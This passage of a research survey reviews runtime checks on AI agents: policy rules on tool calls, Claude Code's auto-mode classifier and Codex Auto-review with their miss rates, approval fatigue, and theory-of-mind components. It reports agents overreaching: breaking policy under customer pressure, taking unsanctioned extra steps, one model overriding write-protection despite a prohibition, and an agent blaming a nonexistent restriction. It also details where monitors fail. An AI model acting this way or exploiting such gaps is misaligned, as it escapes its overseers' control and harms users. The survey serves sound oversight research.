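| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 73.0% | 75.5% |
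| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |

The two GPT-5.2 results agree fairly well even though they come from separately written rules, which makes the unreplicated gain more credible. Palumbo and colleagues also found that success rose by 31 points on the 33 combinations of task and model where a rule blocked something, and barely changed on the other 117. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may break the rules less often.

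How much a model gains from the rules depends on the kind of mistakes it makes, not only on its strength. Zhang and colleagues applied their rules to logs of runs made without them. The rules would have blocked a call in 24 of 100 runs by Qwen3-235B, but in only 7 of 200 by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed. An airline could estimate the possible gain from its own rules by applying them to its logs before deploying them.

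The same study compared refusing a call with two milder options. Without any intervention, Qwen3-235B made 26 write actions that broke a rule. When the scaffold only showed the agent what the rules implied for each record, the agent made 4. When the scaffold returned a call once with a warning but executed it on a second attempt, the agent made 8, often under pressure from the customer. In one case it cancelled an ineligible booking because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. Refusal reduced the number to zero. Success rates under the three options were 52%, 49% and 54%, too close to rank.

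Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. For Gemma, the share of write actions that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The starting share is 66.3% if every change needs its own "yes" from the customer, and 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes. The agent also made fewer write actions, 116 instead of 353, but it completed more tasks, so the fall in violations did not come simply from refusing useful work.

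### Where tools already enforce the rules

Reddy and colleagues ran two negative controls, tests in which their explanation predicts no gain. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already check many conditions. For example, trying to cancel an order that has already shipped returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent learns of its mistake at once. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 when rules repeated such checks, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

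The other control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark in which bad calls generally return errors. Success was 52.5% without a rule that checked whether each call matched an existing tool, and 51.0% with it. The rule never fired in 200 tasks, so it did not cause the difference.

These controls concern task success, but a run can end with the right database and still break a rule. For example, retail tools may enforce an order's status but not the requirement to get the customer's confirmation. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, violations fell from 30.8% of write actions without rules to 6.9% with them, while success hardly changed (52.4% without rules and 50.2% with them). An airline that controls its booking software can avoid the duplication by building each rule into the tool. Separate rules are more useful when the operator can't change the software.

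### Languages for writing rules

Operators can write rules in an ordinary programming language, as Reddy and colleagues did, but a restricted language is easier to read and to check for errors. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced such a language, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, take a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. In tests, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

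A rule about one call can't always express what a policy requires. For example, the airline agent may have to look up a reservation, describe the cancellation and receive a "yes" before it cancels. *Sapien* (2026) uses a language that describes permitted sequences of calls, with conditions on the data carried between them. It allows a call only if the run so far, plus that call, could begin a permitted sequence. Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a logic language developed for databases, and keep a graph of which messages and results may have influenced each action. A rule can then require an approval somewhere in an action's history. In their airline test with 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, including the connection to the server that evaluates the rules.

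Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each call without reference to earlier ones. It blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, regardless of their order. Cedar is the basis of a commercial product that became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product places a gateway between agents and their tools, and AWS says it checks every request that passes through the gateway. It does not protect a tool that the agent can reach by another route.

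The gateway can also hide tools that the rules would always block, so the model never sees them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also explains which facts the model can influence. In a rule about discounts, the customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the agent's call. The rule can limit the quantity to permitted values, but it can't check whether the customer asked for that quantity.

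### Turning written policy into code

Companies usually write their policies in prose, and turning each one into a fixed rule by hand takes time. A language model can translate the prose into code, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that most existing methods leave this to a single model call and do not validate the result. Ideally, the code and the text would agree on every possible action, but nobody can test this directly because the text is often ambiguous.

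Yu and colleagues measured how often a model makes mistakes when translating policy clauses into rules. Their system, NOMOS, has a model read each clause five times and propose rules. It then checks the proposals against the list of tools and keeps those that a majority of the readings support. The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail. Structural defects affected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules, which either could not work as written or applied to the wrong tools.

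One candidate retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool. This blocked the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have continued. Another candidate required the customer's approval before read-only lookups. In a separate set of translations made with the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The checks examine one rule at a time, so they can still miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

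A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy it was translated from. One policy required a telecom agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule instead blocked requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

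The replay missed a subtler error. The system turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a ban on every call to the tool that changes flights, but that tool also upgrades cabins, which the policy allows for basic-economy tickets. The hand-written rules used to score the system contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues' company has not released the system, but they have published the rules it produced.

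Translation can also omit requirements. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write safety rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models may do better, though Yu and colleagues found two of the same kinds of structural defect when a stronger model did the translating.

For broader coverage, Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. They used one model to write the rules, then a program and a second model to criticize them. People had already coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. In replays of recorded runs on ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing.

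The replay measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but did not test whether an agent could still work under them. An agent that received the rejections might have restated the patient's identity and continued, or it might have got stuck. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off entirely.

AWS's product also translates plain English into Cedar. A program checks that the rules refer to real tools, then looks for rules that permit everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports that this makes translation significantly more accurate but gives no error rate. This kind of logical analysis cannot catch a sensible-looking rule that sets the refund limit at $500 when the company meant $50.

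### Conflicts, outdated records and stuck agents

Rules that make sense separately can conflict. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Since a prohibition overrides a permission, gold customers get none of the refunds the first rule allows. AWS's analysis tool can detect this conflict before the rules take effect.

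A change of policy is harder to detect. If the airline shortens its free cancellation period from 24 hours to 12, the old rule keeps allowing free cancellations for 24 hours until somebody updates it. Written policy can also differ from practice from the start. τ²-bench's policy bars the agent from cancelling partly flown trips, but some of the benchmark's reference solutions include such cancellations, so Zhang and colleagues removed that condition from their rules.

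A correct rule can still fail if the data it relies on is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated projects by adding errors to the record their check used. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with about 1.9. The agent had no way to appeal the check's decisions, so a wrong entry could block correct work for the rest of the run.

After a correct rejection, the agent may still fail to find another way to complete the task. Even with rules, GPT-4o-mini failed two-thirds of its runs on the tasks where a rule fired. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. Yu and colleagues describe an agent whose approved booking failed because of a formatting error. When it tried again, the rule treated the customer's "yes" as already used and blocked the call. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm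 again, but it blamed a system restriction and transferred the case to a person.

Rules also can't make an agent do something it has left out. If the agent never offers a refund that the customer is owed, there is no call to check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out another difficulty in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the customer has to carry out some of the required steps using tools that the agent can't call. A check on the agent's calls does not control those steps.

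A rule that applies the policy correctly may still allow something the policy's writers did not expect. In one τ²-bench task, the reference solution takes a reservation that is ineligible for cancellation, upgrades it to business class, and then cancels it. The policy permits each step, so Zhang and colleagues' rules allow both. To prevent this, an airline would have to change its policy as well as its code.

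What the system records determines how much of a policy fixed rules can cover. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that most agent benchmarks specify no verifiable safety requirements, but simple rules can enforce many of the requirements that do exist. In a flight-booking environment built for *PROBE* (2026), programs could check compliance with 16 of 20 policies using tool calls, results, replies and the database. A person or another model has to interpret the conversation to check the other four, which concern whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation and kept internal pricing confidential.

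## Policy checks made by a second model or by the user

Some rules depend on what a person meant, which no database records. In an incident at the AI company Anthropic, a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A fixed rule against all such deletions would also block the ones users ask for. Enforcing "delete only what the user wants deleted" requires a person or a model to compare the command with the request.

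Built-in controls can't enforce many of the rules that developers write for agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An automatic classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to one of Claude Code's built-in controls, and human labels suggest that the true share is well below that. These controls can match a command or a file path, but enforcing a rule such as "never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains.

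*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent "overeager" when it does harmless work but takes extra steps the user never sanctioned. In its benchmark, Claude Code did this in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do and in 17.1% when the prompt didn't, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Agents seem to follow stated limits better than limits they have to infer.

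Stated limits don't always hold either. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with three models in three tempting situations. In about seven in ten continuations, the agent received the lowest possible score for overreach. But when a file was write-protected, Kimi K3 kept overriding the protection even after a CLAUDE.md file prohibited it, while the other two models stopped doing so entirely.

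### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or editing files. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, passes most of these decisions to a second language model, the classifier. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation, describe the steps:

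1. The scaffold applies the user's own fixed rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules broad enough to let through any command at all.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly run without review. Developers can inspect and reverse such edits with version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
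4. The first stage gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass here.
5. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage receives the same input, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
6. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the scaffold goes back to asking the user.

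Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. Now the agent keeps working but still doesn't take the blocked action.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the CLAUDE.md file. The scaffold removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

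If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, because tool results are left out of the classifier's input. Anthropic has since restored a few facts to that input. For example, before the agent runs a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, the scaffold checks whether there are any and adds the result to the input.

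The classifier mostly judges whether the user has consented to an action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. The approval must be specific, so "you can force-push" permits a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, only if the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A limit such as "don't push" applies until the user lifts it, but it can be lost when the scaffold shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

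### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and on 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions.

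The second stage can only release actions that the first has blocked, so it can't add false stops or prevent misses. Whether it is worth adding depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block 93 of them, along with about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would block 83, along with about 400 harmless ones. The second stage avoids about 8,100 false stops but lets through ten more dangerous actions, which is worthwhile unless one miss does more harm than about 800 false stops. Anthropic says a false stop usually makes the agent retry once. Deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 800 retries, but deleting a stray scratch file would not.

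The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents nine actions out of 52. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and the rise from 6.6% comes from five or six actions. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this same collection, so its 6.6% is probably lower than it would be on new cases. The collection contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it leaves out undiscovered mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong thing without anyone finding out.

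In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

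Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of case. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear, but the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because over a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, which is no better than chance.

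Ji and colleagues point out that their prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict the 17%. The classifier has also switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 since March and now receives more context, so it may do better on such prompts.

### Approval fatigue

The alternative to a classifier is to ask the user, and users nearly always approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject, but a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

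Users' attempts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, the alternative to auto mode was often no check at all.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavier users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

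For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because tired users also click "yes". They also recommend separate answers for "not this command" and "not this approach", so that the agent can determine how much to change after a refusal.

### Testers against the classifier

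When Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August, it published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then evaluated the same commands.

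| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study's design probably widened it. The testers weren't protecting their own code or data, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The commands were also clearly dangerous and, since the study inserted them, the user had presumably said nothing that might count as permission. The classifier therefore didn't have to judge consent, which caused most of its misses in March. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped safe commands in this experiment, so auto mode's higher catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to block more commands of every kind.

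About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command.

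The company also has an interest in the result. It paid for the study, published it in the announcement of the new default, and sells a product that people use more when they can leave it running. But in the same announcement, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People did far better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had escalated and blocked 53.9%. The model had escalated all seven overreaching actions, so every failure in the second group came from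 a person approving one.

The third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. (Yan recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random.)

Yan's participants each saw at most 18 plain-language prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers. The overreach was also milder. For example, 88% of the group asked to approve every action accepted a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, so the approval isn't necessarily a mistake.

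Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

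### Output and cause

According to Anthropic, auto mode users at companies that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because developers who were already productive, or whose work suits long unattended runs, may have been the first to switch.

Following the same people over time would remove lasting differences between them from the comparison. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined Microsoft engineers before and after a rollout of Claude Code and a similar tool in January 2026. Its data collection ended before the company began moving most engineers off Claude Code, because forced switching would have looked like free choice. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, adopters merged more pull requests, and the increase lasted. But the study concerns whether engineers used a coding agent, not who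 approved its actions. An engineer might also adopt a new tool and merge more code because they have a busy quarter ahead.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects customer accounts for Anthropic's website. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. However, if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session that sends it 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore have seen the same figure even if no agent had tried anything dangerous.

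### Checks and confirmations in other products

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox with limited file access and no network, where most actions run without review. It must request permission to act outside the sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and asked the user three times, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

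The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, so it wrongly stopped 0.9% if the users were right. Some users may have approved requests without reading them, in which case a refusal could have been the better decision. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee and say that it never evaluates what happens inside the sandbox.

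Products for the general public handle confirmation less consistently. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but still created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred consent from the request. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between constant permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect. They did not measure error rates. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several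 plans.

Research prototypes show the same trade-off between misses and false stops. Yan also built a checker in which a model sorts tools into categories such as "spends money" or "deletes something", so that a user can forbid a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's low-confidence classifications to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the false stops to 7%. This uncertainty gate helped little because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

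| Check | Test cases | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage (Anthropic) | Real actions by staff | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | Real actions by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode's classifier (Ji and colleagues) | Ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic overeager actions; real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
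| Tool categories (Yan) | 120 tools, many of them ambiguous | 14% | 4% |

The table doesn't rank the products because the tests differ so much. Auto mode alone has miss rates from 11% to 70%, depending mainly on how clear it was that the user had not authorized the action.

Before a task starts, a model can also decide which permissions the task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared a small model trained to do this with Claude Haiku, a general model given a few examples. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku in 11%, but Haiku left the agent with more risky permissions that it didn't need. Tasks missing a necessary permission would fail if nobody were available to grant it.

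Some developers trust auto mode with code but not with messages to other people. In Vorwerck's account, an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set it never to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but manually checks every review Claude Code writes of a colleague's work.

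## Modelling what other people know and want

Judging how a colleague will take a message depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to other people and to reason from their point of view. A classifier that compares a command with the user's request does not make this judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects theory of mind with planning, because it lets people anticipate others' reactions before acting.

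### From belief tests to a working component

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Language models can pass such tests, but the stories may have been in their training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant by Ullman (2023) in which the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, often passed the original but failed the variant.

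A harder objection, which applies to older and newer models alike, is that an agent can answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly and then act without taking them into account. Testing for this means running the same agent with and without a component that models other people, and comparing what it does. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to build. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the editors describe a "ravine" between scientists' and engineers' understanding of theory of mind.

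As a component of an agent, it can work in four steps:

1. Observe the person's messages and actions.
2. Write or update an estimate of what the person believes and wants.
3. Predict how the person would respond to each action the agent might take.
4. Choose an action on the basis of those predictions.

In the earlier joint booking example, the agent would estimate in step 2 that the second traveller still expects to fly on Friday and predict in step 3 that she would turn up on the wrong day, so it would ask first.

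### A vague request and a record of past sessions

In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) pair a coding agent with a second agent that models the user. They explain why with the example of a developer who tells a coding agent to "implement a web scraper", a program that collects data from web pages. The Python libraries requests and httpx would both work, but nothing in the current conversation shows which one the developer prefers.

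The partner keeps three levels of memory: transcripts of past sessions, notes on what the user wanted in each session, and an overall profile. For example, the developer may have replaced requests with httpx in two earlier sessions and complained about being asked too many questions. When the new request arrives, the coding agent consults its partner, which reads the profile and can search the older records. The partner replies that this developer uses httpx and likes short exchanges. The coding agent then chooses httpx and asks only which site to scrape. Without the record, it would have to guess the library or ask about it.

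Zhou and colleagues tested the design on 500 software repairs. They turned each bug report into a vague request and matched it with one of 15 developer profiles, each with 20 past sessions. GPT-5 played the developer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the agent fixed 59.7% of the bugs with the partner and 18.1% without it. A bug counted as fixed only if the repair passed the original software tests.

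Access to the history alone does not explain the gain. An agent that searched the old transcripts without a partner did worse than the pair, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered success from 18.7% to 14.4%. But some of the gain may come simply from having a second agent, since adding the partner also raised success from 51.9% to 63.4% on a related benchmark with no past sessions. Testing a partner with no information about the user would have helped separate the two effects.

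The software tests also don't check which library a developer likes, so a profile can only help indirectly. One likely way is by helping the agent ask better questions. Some of the simulated developers, who know the full bug report, answer only one question and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many at once. An agent that has learned this can get more of the report from them. If profiles help this way, the size of the gain depends partly on how GPT-5 plays the developer.

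The simulated developers' average satisfaction, rated from 1 to 5, rose from 2.57 to 3.62. They also gave high ratings to failed repairs more often (21.5% with the partner, 8.8% without it), usually because the agent had investigated well or communicated clearly, so a high rating doesn't prove that the repair worked. The partner added about $0.17 to a session that otherwise cost $1.08. In a smaller test with GPT-5 nano as the partner, it added $0.02 and the pair still fixed 38% of the bugs.

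In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. The trial had no control group and did not measure whether the work improved, and people who use coding agents tend to approve most of what they see. The partner's confidence was more informative than the acceptance rates. In a sample of 50 suggestions, it was typically 90–95% for successful suggestions and often around 70% for failures. An uncertainty gate could use that difference to decide when to ask the developer.

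A stored profile can also be wrong. In the proceedings that Alon and colleagues edited, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an agent that introduces students in an online degree program to each other and has served over 11,000 users. In their example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and the agent records Seoul as his current location. When the student objects, the proposed design traces the mistake to the step that read his post, corrects the record and explains the correction. Without this correction, the agent would keep recommending people in the wrong city.

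### Experiments that add or remove the component

*Project Sid* (2024) put groups of agents into the video game Minecraft. Each agent had a social awareness module that interpreted cues from the others. In one test, a character called Lila spoke to an agent affectionately, then with annoyance, then affectionately again. The agent's notes about her followed these changes, but without the module it lost track of how she felt. This test covered only social judgement. In another, a chef with a limited supply of food gave more to the characters he believed valued him, which suggests that these beliefs influenced his actions. *Project Sid* doesn't report a run of the chef without the module, so an ordinary agent reading the same conversations might have done the same.

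Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tied the estimate more closely to action. In one of their games, two players collect tokens for rock, paper or scissors and then duel. The agent, based on GPT-4, writes several hypotheses about its opponent, such as "always plays rock", and uses each to predict the next duel. A correct prediction earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = −1. The hypothesis's value V then changes by

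V ← V + 0.3(r − V).

If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and plans around it. One wrong prediction would then lower V from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent would start looking for a better explanation.

The comparison agent had the same planning and tools but no theory-of-mind module. The table gives average rewards over five episodes for some of the 30 scenarios.

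| Game | Other player | With module | Without module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Always plays rock | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Counters the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Cooking together | Skilled | 628.3 | 402.9 |
| Cooking together | Unhelpful | 426.8 | 292.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Copies the agent's last move | 52.5 | 42.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 |
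| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 |

These are gains in the task itself, though the module made little difference or did harm in parts of the prisoner's dilemma. The timing of the rewards is better evidence that the inference guided the agent's play. In rock, paper, scissors, rewards were near zero or negative while the agent was gathering information, and consistently high once it validated a hypothesis. However, the games involve simple strategies and quick feedback, unlike dealing with an airline customer. An episode also cost about $10 with the module and $4 without it.

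The reported benefit is smaller with human partners. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), people worked with a robot that had to infer their goal. Giving the robot a theory-of-mind module reduced the average number of steps they needed from 6.4 to 5.2, but everyone finished the task with or without it.

Prediction can also make an agent worse. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had a robot and a simulated human do 1,000 household tasks together without talking. In some runs, each agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room. In others, the agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. For DeepSeek V3.2, wasted effort fell from 38.2% to 28.1%, while success hardly changed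 (82.3% and 83.6%). Requiring a prediction lowered success by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent would leave a job to its partner because it wrongly predicted that the partner was about to do it. The predictions were often poor. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models predicted the wrong kind of action more than half the time. The prediction prompts also described the partner's tools, so their extra length could explain part of the effect. Each combination was run only once, but a drop in 15 of 16 combinations is unlikely to be chance.

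The household agents reasoned from untested predictions, whereas the game-playing agent scored its hypotheses and dropped those that failed. That could explain why prediction helped in one case and hurt in the other, although the tasks and models differ too. Reasoning further ahead may not solve the problem, because two agents that each adjust to the other can still get in each other's way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that modelling what a partner thinks about the agent does not always help, and studies whether partners do better when they reason to the same depth.

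Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested the objection about belief tests directly. They applied four methods that raise models' scores on such tests, two based on prompts and two on training, to Llama-3.1-8B, and three of the four to GPT-4o. They had the models help simulated users with mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding and document editing. No method produced a significant improvement. On the question-answering tasks, the best GPT-4o version scored 83.4% and the original 83.2%.

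Some methods improved emotional-support conversations, but the gains were often too small for the 100 people in a separate user study to notice. So the objection holds for these methods, which taught models to answer questions about beliefs. The components that clearly raised task success gave the agent information it had lacked, such as a record of the user's habits or a tally of which predictions had come true.

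### Bargaining for a user

An agent that negotiates for someone has to consider two people's wishes at once. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests this by having an agent schedule a meeting with another person's agent or buy a product from a seller's agent. The main score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. If the seller would accept $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, the buyer's agent scores 0.1 for a price of $98.

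Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of them among the latest models. They nearly always completed the task, but their outcome scores in purchases were close to zero. A second score, due diligence, compares each step with what a competent representative would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal in 95% of purchases. The other three bargained diligently but still got poor deals in roughly 90% of purchases. Explicit instructions to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, but barely affected GPT-4.1's.

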